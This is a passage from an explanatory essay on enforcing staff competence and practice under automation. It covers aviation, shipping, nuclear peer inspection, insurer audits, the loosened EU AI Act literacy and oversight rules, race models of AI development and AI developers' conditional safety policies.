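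These minimums are easy to enforce because employers already record every flight and shift, so an inspector can find a breach by reading the log. The penalty is also proportionate, because an airline loses the use of only the pilot who is out of practice. Regulators can lower the minimum for all competitors at once, as they did during the pandemic.

Some evidence supports counting recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But a minimum practice requirement protects only the skills it counts. A landing can count even if the autopilot flew the aircraft until shortly before touchdown, and the pilots in Casner's study, who were presumably legal to fly, still followed false airspeed readings.

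The reactor rules partly address this problem by requiring operators to take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, in a simulator where necessary. The test and practice probably matter more than the shifts, because 56 quiet hours in a control room might do little to prepare someone for an emergency. Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks, but these have not always tested flying without automation.

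### Hand-flying that nobody counted

In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had no way of telling how often airline pilots fly by hand (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*). Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but they had no industry-wide data to support this.

The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed their own data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The written policy resembled the FAA's advice to promote hand-flying when conditions allow, so an inspector who read only the policy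 might have approved it.

Training did not reliably give pilots practice in manual flying. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed set an amount of time for it, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake during the test. Candidates can therefore pass without showing the examiner much about how they would fly without the autopilot.

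Pilots' own accounts can't replace this information. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. This is a worse result for handling than Casner's, but the sample was small, and flying on basic instruments tests more than aircraft control.

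The auditors asked the FAA for a standard to judge whether pilots get enough manual practice. The agency agreed but said its 2013 training rule already met the need. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. Airlines have had to provide those exercises since 2019, so the audit's description of simulator training is out of date. But the requirement sets no minimum for flying by hand with passengers on board. The auditors expected opportunities for that to keep shrinking as the FAA introduced more flight paths designed for automation.

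Measuring hand-flying would not be technically hard, since aircraft already record when the autopilot is on. But airlines share flight data with the FAA under voluntary programmes that largely protect them from penalties, and some might stop if the agency used the data to enforce a hand-flying quota. Pilots already avoid hand-flying for fear that their own airline will flag a mistake. A rule that made airlines report only the total hours flown by hand, with no details of individual flights, might avoid most of this problem.

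### More simulators and the same number of inspectors

Practice in a simulator is useful only if the simulator behaves like the aircraft. GAO reported in September 2026 that the number of US simulators rose from 190 in 1990 to 1,181 in 2025, while the FAA office that checks them grew from 23 staff to 25, of whom 14 were inspectors. The number of simulators per employee rose from about eight to 47.

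The office coped by inspecting many simulators less often. In 2019 it began extending the normal 12-month interval between inspections for simulators with good records, and some now go up to 36 months without one. It carried out roughly 825 evaluations a year between 2019 and 2024, while the number of simulators grew by 18%. A fault that appears at a random time goes undetected for six months on average with yearly inspections, and for 18 months with inspections every three years, unless the company that runs the simulator finds it first.

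Longer intervals between inspections affect the compliance condition in the same way. If an inspection always uncovers a certain kind of neglect, inspecting every three years instead of every year cuts the yearly chance of detection from 100% to 33% and triples the penalty needed to deter that neglect.

Concentrating on the worst performers is still a sensible way to use 14 inspectors. The office can shorten the interval between evaluations to six months for a simulator that does badly. Officials told GAO that they had completed every required evaluation on time, but this is weak evidence that evaluations are frequent enough, because the office itself sets the intervals, within the 36-month legal limit. Officials also said that a staff shortage could put future evaluations at risk.

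Some companies wanted more inspections. One asked the office to take its simulators off the extended schedule because it valued the inspectors' feedback. Officials told GAO that they would not consider such requests because the schedule is meant to reduce the number of inspections. Another company increased its own internal checks to make up for having fewer inspections. GAO interviewed only ten companies, so it is hard to know how many others did the same, though those ten ran more than 62% of the simulators.

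The inspectors' expertise has gaps too. Between them, they hold about 35 of the roughly 110 type ratings needed to match every aircraft that the simulators copy. Those 35 cover the most common airliners. For other aircraft, inspectors rely partly on a pilot whom the rules require the inspected company to supply, or on help from other FAA offices. GAO recommended that the FAA fill its critical skills gaps and discuss inspection intervals with the companies, and the transport department agreed to both. GAO did not recommend a particular number of new inspectors.

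### Rating other countries' regulators

The FAA can't supervise training at every foreign airline that competes on US routes, so it assesses the airlines' home regulators. Since 1992 it has checked whether these regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. Those standards include three takeoffs and landings in 90 days for pilots, so the checks indirectly support the same minimum amount of practice abroad.

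A country that passes the FAA's safety assessment receives a Category 1 rating. If it fails, it receives Category 2, and its airlines can keep their existing US services but can't add new ones. US airlines also can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under a US flight code. A country can fail because it lacks trained staff or technical expertise, as the FAA explained when it downgraded Costa Rica. The early assessments found two-thirds of the regulators deficient, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice proposing changes to the system.

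Mexico's experience suggests that the threat of a downgrade can lead to funding for inspectors. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and by August 2026 it was at risk of returning there. Unnamed sources quoted in El Financiero's *EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC* (2026) said that Mexico's regulator was weak in staffing, budget and English. In October, Mexico still had its Category 1 rating but had to resolve 21 findings before a final decision in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) gave December as the deadline for the fixes.

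That month the transport minister promised the regulator a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, the German site airliners.de reported in *FAA-Herabstufung* (2026). It is unclear whether the money will arrive, or whether it will continue once the threat has passed. Mexico presumably satisfied the FAA in 2023, but three years later it faced a new list of failings.

Market access can also work as a reward. In 2026, Kazakhstan went through a five-day audit as a step towards the FAA's Category 1 safety rating and US flights by its airline Air Astana (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*).

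The weakness of this system is that it punishes airlines for what their government does. After a downgrade, a Mexican airline that trains its pilots well loses its new routes along with one that doesn't, and neither can restore the rating by itself. This gives the airline a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator, which would also inspect its domestic rivals. But an airline with no plans to grow in the United States has little to lose. Mexican airlines do plan to grow there. CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes* (2026) reported that they were working to use newly reopened US routes from Mexico City and had said publicly that they didn't expect a downgrade.

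Ratings also become outdated. In its 2024 notice, the FAA acknowledged that a rating is unreliable if the two regulators have had little contact since the assessment, and proposed removing inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four. There is also a conflict of interest, because US airlines gain when a foreign competitor can't expand. The FAA judges countries against ICAO's standards instead of American ones, which limits the room for favouritism, but it still decides which countries have met them.

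### Detaining ships

Shipowners can choose which country's flag a ship flies, and some countries attract owners with low fees and light supervision. An owner who dislikes one country's training rules can therefore register the ship in another. Port inspectors address this by checking ships where they do business, whatever flag they fly.

The main international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) allows officials to board a foreign ship in port and check that the crew hold the right certificates. If a serious shortcoming makes the ship dangerous, they can detain it until the owner fixes the problem. They must treat ships from countries outside the convention no more favourably, so an owner can't avoid these checks by registering a ship in a country that hasn't joined.

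European countries began coordinating their port inspections in 1982 under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground and spilled its cargo off Brittany. Its members now carry out around 17,000 inspections a year and detain the ship in about one in 25. They share their results, inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones every two or three years, and can ban a ship from all the region's ports after repeated detentions.

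When inspections are frequent, a modest penalty can be enough to deter violations. Suppose an owner saves $50,000 a year by hiring an engineer who lacks the right certificate, and has a 50% chance of being caught each year. Ignoring accidents and rivals, the penalty has to exceed $100,000 to make this unprofitable on average. A ship that earns $20,000 a day loses $100,000 in five days of detention. Port officials can detain one ship without a court case and without disrupting an entire shipping line.

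Inspections seem to change what shipowners do. In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found from Swedish records for 1996 to 2001 that ships tended to have fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. But most deficiencies concern equipment, documents and working conditions, so this is weak evidence about crews' skills.

Port officials mostly see certificates, which are an imperfect guide to skill. An officer can renew one with 12 months of sea service in the previous five years, and so could have spent four of those years ashore. Certificates can also be fake. In 2001, researchers at Cardiff University working for the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, counted more than 12,000 detected forgeries. STCW lets inspectors assess the crew's ability directly only if they have clear grounds, such as a collision or erratic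 steering. Under other safety rules, inspectors can ask for a fire or abandon-ship drill, which is a much better test of whether the crew can cope in an emergency.

The European Union also inspects the countries that train seafarers, much as the FAA assesses foreign regulators. Its inspectors repeatedly found shortcomings in the Philippines from 2006, and the European Commission eventually threatened to stop recognising Philippine certificates. In 2023 it decided to keep recognising them, citing the country's efforts to improve. Tens of thousands of Filipino officers worked on European ships, so withdrawing recognition would have hurt European shipowners too. The threat did prompt reforms, but only after many years, perhaps because everyone could see this.

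### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission blamed poor training, among other failings. Before the end of the year, the companies that owned US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

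About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear site, including staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work and in the simulator, then grades the plant. INPO's president presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so those whose plants are among the worst find out in front of their peers. INPO also runs the system for accrediting plants' training programmes, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on that system in its own oversight.

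Nuclear plant owners have unusually strong reasons to care about poor training at any one plant, because another serious accident could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes each reactor's owner liable for more than $150 million of the damage from a major accident at any US reactor, once the insurance of the plant where it happened runs out. In the compliance condition, a competitor's poor training is normally a source of lost profit, *m*. In the nuclear industry it also puts complying firms at direct financial risk, which gives them a reason to report and correct it.

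A plant with a poor INPO grade also pays more for insurance every year, even if it has no accident. The plants' owners jointly own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and long shutdowns. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

Peer pressure has still needed government backing. INPO had criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors condemning its management, and its top executives soon left. The operators were licensed, so they had met the formal requirements for competence.

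US plants became much more reliable after INPO's creation. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and plants acquired their own simulators. Inspectors also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

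When INPO began, most of its members were also local monopolies with regulated prices. They could usually pass on the cost of training and had few rivals to lose customers to, so *m* was close to zero. Competition came later, when about half of US reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after the change and found that safety improved. These companies lose revenue during an unplanned shutdown, which may explain part of the improvement. The study's measures don't isolate training, but it is some of the best evidence that stronger competition doesn't have to reduce safety where inspectors reach every plant.

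A peer programme without penalties looks much less promising. The US chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the programme's members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical firms, and possibly more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and did not expel members that fell short. Pollution is easier to measure than operators' skill, so a voluntary training code might do even worse.

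### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that pays for a firm's accidents benefits if the firm's staff can prevent them. It could send an auditor to check training logs, staffing and emergency drills, then charge more if the staff are out of practice. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models whether insurers would do this for firms that sell professional services with the help of AI.

As in Bauer's earlier work, a firm can show its skill by promising compensation. Here it promises its client an amount *D* if the AI makes a mistake and the firm's staff fail to correct it. Clients can treat the promise as a sign of skill only if it would cost an unskilled firm enough extra to put it off. That extra cost is

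*tD*[*r* + (1 + *λ*)(1 − *r*)*q*]Δ*ρ*

where *r* is the share of the payment that the firm bears itself, *λ* is the insurer's markup and *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the firm is. *t* combines the chance that the AI fails with the chance that the client can prove the harm, and Δ*ρ* is the difference between the shares of AI failures that skilled and unskilled staff correct.

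In Bauer's main example, *t* is 15%, the markup is 25%, skilled staff correct 84% of failures, and unskilled staff correct 17%. The table uses these values for a promise of $1 million.

| Who bears the payment | Audit | Extra cost to an unskilled firm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm bears all of it | None | $99,750 |
| The firm bears 40% | None | $39,900 |
| The firm bears 40% | Always reveals skill | $114,700 |
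| The insurer bears all of it | None | $0 |
| The insurer bears all of it | Always reveals skill | $124,700 |

If an insurer covers the full promise and never audits, skilled and unskilled firms pay the same premium, so the promise reveals nothing about skill. The money a firm itself puts at risk still reveals something, but the insurer's money adds information only if the insurer audits. Suppose a firm has $1 million of its own. It can promise $1 million alone, or promise $10 million and have an insurer that never audits cover 90%. In both cases, the promise costs an unskilled firm $99,750 more than a skilled one.

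Insurance without an audit can also weaken a firm's reasons to keep its staff in practice. It lowers *b* in the compliance condition because the insurer pays for much of the harm. If the insurer also charges every firm in a profession the same rate, skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones. In Bauer's example, a skilled firm keeps 49% of the gain from making its promise with a single rate and no audit, and 97% with a full audit.

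In this model, an insurer acting alone never audits, because an audit costs money and would end the overpayment by skilled firms, which is part of the insurer's profit. Some auditing would be better for the firm and its insurer together, and slightly more would be better once clients' interests are counted. Both amounts are small in the example, where the audit reveals a firm's skill 6.5% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. These figures depend on an assumed cost of auditing, and Bauer estimated none of the values from data. The conclusion that insurers will audit too little is more persuasive than any particular figure for how much they should audit.

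Real insurers may have stronger reasons to audit than Bauer's insurer, which earns a fixed markup and can't refuse customers based on their skill. A real insurer might use audits to win the safest firms from its competitors. Still, Bauer's concern fits the evidence on workplace injuries, which were more strongly linked to financial pressure at firms whose premiums depended less on their claims.

Bauer proposes standards for disclosing how carefully an insurer checks its customers, so that a skilled firm could pay for a proper audit and show clients that it had passed. Clients who can see the result may need the firm's promise less. The promise would then matter less as a signal, but training would not suffer, because a firm that let its skills lapse would still fail the audit.

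The nuclear companies avoided much of the problem by owning their insurer. They pay for inspections through INPO but also bear the losses that inspections prevent, so they have no reason to prefer an insurer that doesn't inspect. This arrangement is easier to copy in an industry with a few dozen large sites than in one with thousands of small firms, where a single audit might cost more than a year's premium.

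## Whether competence rules would survive competition in AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the closest thing to a general competence requirement for people who work with AI. It covers the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Three of its articles concern what staff must know or be able to do. In July 2026, just before enforcement was due to begin, lawmakers loosened one and postponed the other two.

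### What the AI Act requires of staff

The original wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to the law firm William Fry's comparison of the old and proposed texts, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. A doctor who learned when a diagnostic tool tends to be wrong could meet that definition without ever practising diagnosis unaided.

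Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI that selects job applicants, scores borrowers or acts as a safety component in certain products. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding or stopping them and staying aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. If a system identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

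Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how these people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could manage while part of the system was down. Someone overseeing a system may also correctly stop it when it is faulty and then be unable to do its work. That matters little to a company that can delay hiring for a week, but much more to a hospital that has to keep providing emergency care.

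A deployer might also try to satisfy Article 26 by counting overseers, but a headcount can hide a shortage of the people who matter most. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so their average load grew from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

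National regulators have not filled these gaps for Article 4. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that firms need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer, and face no regular advance checks. The guidance suggests refresher training because AI systems and their uses may change, but doesn't mention skills fading. It does recommend keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a firm's duty of care if someone is harmed.

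### How lawmakers loosened the rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have ended firms' AI literacy duty and told the Commission and national governments to encourage literacy instead. It would also have postponed the rules for high-risk AI until technical standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than a fixed date.

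Competitiveness was central to the case for the changes. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) traces the argument to Mario Draghi, who warned in his report on the EU economy that excessive regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs. The European Commission said in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that it wanted companies to spend less time on compliance and more on innovating and expanding. The Commission estimated that the amendments would save companies up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from the change to AI literacy.

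So the largest single saving came from relaxing a rule about what staff know. It amounts to only about €1 a year for each of the EU's roughly 200 million workers. A cost that small seems unlikely to decide whether European firms can compete, although it may burden small companies more.

The European Commission made a better argument in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national governments. It said the duty was vaguely worded, but authorities could still fine firms for breaking it. A firm could therefore spend money on training without knowing whether it had done enough. The Commission had considered keeping the duty without the fines, but thought this would probably undermine the duty. It also thought a more precise duty would be hard to write because firms' needs differ so much. The requirement that pilots make three landings in 90 days is easier to define because every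 airline pilot has to land.

The EU's data protection authorities jointly argued that firms should keep the literacy duty and that any new duty on governments should add to firms' responsibilities, not replace them (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Niestadt reports that a European doctors' association also wanted to keep the requirement for a sufficient level of literacy. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission had presented far-reaching changes as technical ones and had done no impact assessment.

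Parliament and the national governments agreed on a compromise, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026. It took effect on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Requirement | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Firms take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage firms to do so | Firms take measures to support literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
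| Oversight of high-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring | From August 2026 | When standards or guidance are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | When standards or guidance are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |

Of the three duties, only the weakened one on literacy applies in December 2026. The original version had applied since February 2025, but enforcement was not due to start until 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The looser version replaced it six days before that date, so there is no record of how well the stricter one would have worked.

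Competition doesn't fully explain the delay to the high-risk rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that firms were waiting for. Lawmakers also rejected the Commission's plan to end firms' literacy duty altogether. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still demands too much and that the changes to it were mostly cosmetic and bought time.

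Some gaps will remain after 2028. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendments also move AI in machinery to a separate law. The Commission must carry over the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26, so the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers will not apply to that machinery. Other safety laws may still require factories to train their operators. The Commission has proposed a similar move for medical devices, which would affect AI like that in the colonoscopy studies.

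### Two accounts of a race

The European debate was about the cost of rules to ordinary businesses. Researchers who study competition between AI developers have asked more generally when a competitor will give up safety to get ahead.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the pessimistic case in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

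A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The quantity *e* measures enmity. If it is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Safety also falls when *μ* is small, because differences in skill then matter less and a team can more easily win by taking risks.

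When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second-placed team, Δ. The leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

again up to 1. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The table shows the results when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

| Teams | Safety if nobody knows any capability | Average safety if all capabilities are public |
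|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Adding a team can sometimes make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low (0.1), adding a third team raises average safety from about 61% to 62.5%. The best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can choose a little more safety and still win.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize, that every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and that only the winner's safety matters. They also assume that teams can't make agreements or inspect one another, and that no court, customer or regulator punishes a team that neglects safety. Conditions are quite different in a market where many firms keep selling for years and each is liable for its own accidents.

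Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield relaxed several of these assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers, courts and regulators can make safety worth paying for, though less reliably when outsiders can't judge how safe a product is. Where those pressures are too weak, developers may still cooperate. The table illustrates how, using invented numbers for one developer's payoff depending on what it and its rival do.

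| | Rival pays for safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for safety | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts safety | 8 | 5 |

This developer does best by matching its rival. It will pay for safety if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the rival will too. But if being the only one to cut safety were worth 12 instead of 8, the developer would gain by cutting it, no matter what it expected the rival to do.

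Askell and her colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain when both pay, a smaller loss from paying alone, a smaller gain from cutting alone, and a worse outcome when both cut. The last four are changes to the payoffs in the table. If paying alone were worth 4 instead of 2, for example, the developer would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would pay. Their account is more hopeful than the race model because, in it, developers and governments can change these payoffs. But their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate the payoffs for real AI companies.

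### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some evidence comes from AI developers' own safety policies, which say when a company would relax its precautions because of what its rivals do.

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. It could loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the overall risk. It also promised to acknowledge that risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

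Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went further and dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

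The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no such exception. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because OpenAI's own precautions might then do less to reduce the total risk, according to the company. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

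Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, the framework warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them.

These policies fit both accounts of racing. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is ahead matches the behavior of the leader in the race model, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The exceptions also match the behavior of the developer in the payoff table, which is willing to take precautions if others do. OpenAI's condition limits how far it can reduce its safeguards, but if several companies had the same exception, the least careful developer could lead the rest to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

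However, an exception that lets a company cut safety measures doesn't show that the company has cut them. Anthropic also gave reasons for its 2026 revision that had little to do with rivals, including the difficulty of measuring whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The policies concern other safety measures, such as delaying a model or protecting it from theft, so they are only indirect evidence about whether companies would keep people able to take over from automation.

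### How human practice differs

Part of the companies' reasoning doesn't apply to keeping people in practice. If a rival releases a model that helps people make weapons, holding back a similar model may prevent little harm. But a hospital whose staff can work without AI protects its own patients, whatever other hospitals do.

| Safety measure | What a company gives up | Can rivals see if it cuts? | What it gains if rivals don't follow |
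|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model | Sales and its lead over rivals | Usually, from the release date | Fewer accidents with its own model, but a rival's may cause the same harm |
| Protecting a model from theft | Money and some research speed | Rarely, unless someone steals the model | Its own model stays secure, but thieves may steal a rival's |
| Keeping people in practice | Working time and wages | Rarely, unless the AI fails | Its own work can continue during a failure |

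In the payoff table, this private benefit raises an employer's payoff from paying when its rivals don't. The employer therefore needs less trust in its rivals to keep its staff in practice than to delay a product, though it may still lose money by doing so.

### The cost as AI gets faster

As long as people do or direct the work, spending 5% of their time practising reduces their output by at most 5%. Even that could matter to an AI developer in a close race. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approved it. If a developer's engineers worked without AI 5% of the time and its progress slowed in proportion, a 12-month project would take about 19 days longer. A company with a three-month lead would still be well ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind. The delay would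 be shorter if AI agents kept working while the engineers practised.

When AI can do the work without people, a firm that wants people able to take over has to pay for a reserve it doesn't otherwise need. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people at $100,000 each, or $100 million a year, and an AI becomes able to do all their work for $10 million a year. Keeping 50 people in practice as a reserve costs $5 million. That would once have been 5% of the wage bill, but it now makes the firm's costs 50% higher than those of a rival with no reserve. If the price of the AI falls to $1 million, the firm's costs are six times its rival's. The firm could then struggle to match its rival's prices, even though the reserve costs no more than before.

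This is a serious problem for a voluntary policy in a market where customers choose mainly on price. A shared rule could still work, because customers would pay only $6 million for something that used to cost $100 million. But firms would have more reason to evade the rule as AI improved, because an evader could undercut the others by a wider margin.

A country would lose much less, because only some jobs need a human fallback. If a tenth of its workers spent 5% of their time practising and produced nothing during that time, the economy would produce about 0.5% less. With growth of 5% a year, it would reach any given level of output about five weeks later. That is a small loss for a fallback in hospitals and power stations. A delay would matter more if the rule also slowed military or AI research, where governments care more about being ahead of a particular rival.

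### Why a shortfall is hard to see

Companies can easily see their rivals' prices, product launches and test scores, but not how many hours their rivals' staff work without AI or how well they do it.

In the race model, secrecy about capability reduces danger, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell exactly how much safety to give up. Secrecy about safety practices is less helpful. In the payoff example, a developer that thinks there is a 50% chance its rival will pay for safety will cut its own spending, even if the rival was willing to pay and both would have been better off if they had paid.

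Publishing test results would help. An outside tester could have staff do a sample of their work without AI, including the planted errors that Gan and Gan suggest. The tester would have to choose the date and the people, since a firm could otherwise train a small team to pass. This would be feasible for hospitals and accounting firms but much harder between states, because few governments would let a rival's inspectors find out what their military staff couldn't do without AI.

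### Enforcement that could carry over

A minimum practice requirement would probably be the easiest existing arrangement to copy. Many AI systems already record who uses them and when, so a regulator could require radiologists, for instance, to read a certain number of images each year with the AI turned off. As with pilots' landings, a count alone wouldn't show how well people performed, so the regulator would also need to test them regularly on the work they would have to take over.

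The AI Act already allows large enough penalties. Deployers that break Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A firm like the airline in the earlier example, with $15 billion in revenue and $17 million a year to gain by cutting training, could be fined up to about $450 million. If courts imposed the maximum, that would be enough to deter the firm even if inspectors caught only one offender in 26. But nobody has defined the "necessary competence" that overseers must have, so an inspector can't easily prove that they lack it.

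Governments could apply a competence rule to foreign competitors by making it a condition of market access, as they do with rules in aviation and shipping. The AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, and some foreign deployers whose AI produces results for use there. It doesn't protect a European firm competing in Asia or the United States against companies that face no such rule. Competence rules should therefore last longest in local services with few foreign competitors, such as hospitals, electricity grids and breast screening. They would be harder to sustain in software or accounting, where customers can easily buy from abroad.

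Peer inspection might suit the leading AI developers, because there are few of them and a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share research and safety practices. They did not set it up to grade its members or charge them more for insurance, as the US nuclear industry does. The record of the chemical industry's voluntary code gives little reason to expect much from the forum without such penalties.

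### Could upkeep survive without a treaty?

Some employers may keep people in practice even without a rule, because it is in their own interest. In the airline example, a generous amount of extra practice cost about 27 cents per passenger. AI could also make practice cheaper, for instance by generating realistic cases or simulating a failing system. A company might then give its staff useful training for much less than a full-flight simulator costs.

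An employer that can keep working during an outage may also gain an advantage. If firms that rely on the same AI provider all lost it at once, those with a working fallback could serve their rivals' customers. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. Part of Delta's trouble was software that couldn't reassign crews fast enough, so the case is better evidence for the value of quick recovery than of manual skill.

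Practice may also help with recruitment. Singh and colleagues cite surveys in which workers highly value learning, and note that many employers pay standard rates for similar jobs, so they can't simply outbid one another. The chance to build skills is more likely to attract programmers early in their careers than people hired as a reserve, who would spend most of their time preparing for a failure.

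Low costs may not protect training, because employers have often cut it even when it was cheap. The Texas City refinery saved only about $840,000 a year by cutting its training. The argument that outages give employers a reason to keep a fallback is strongest when failures are short and frequent, because managers are then regularly reminded why they pay for one. It weakens as AI becomes more reliable, even though a rare long failure may harm others as much as ever.

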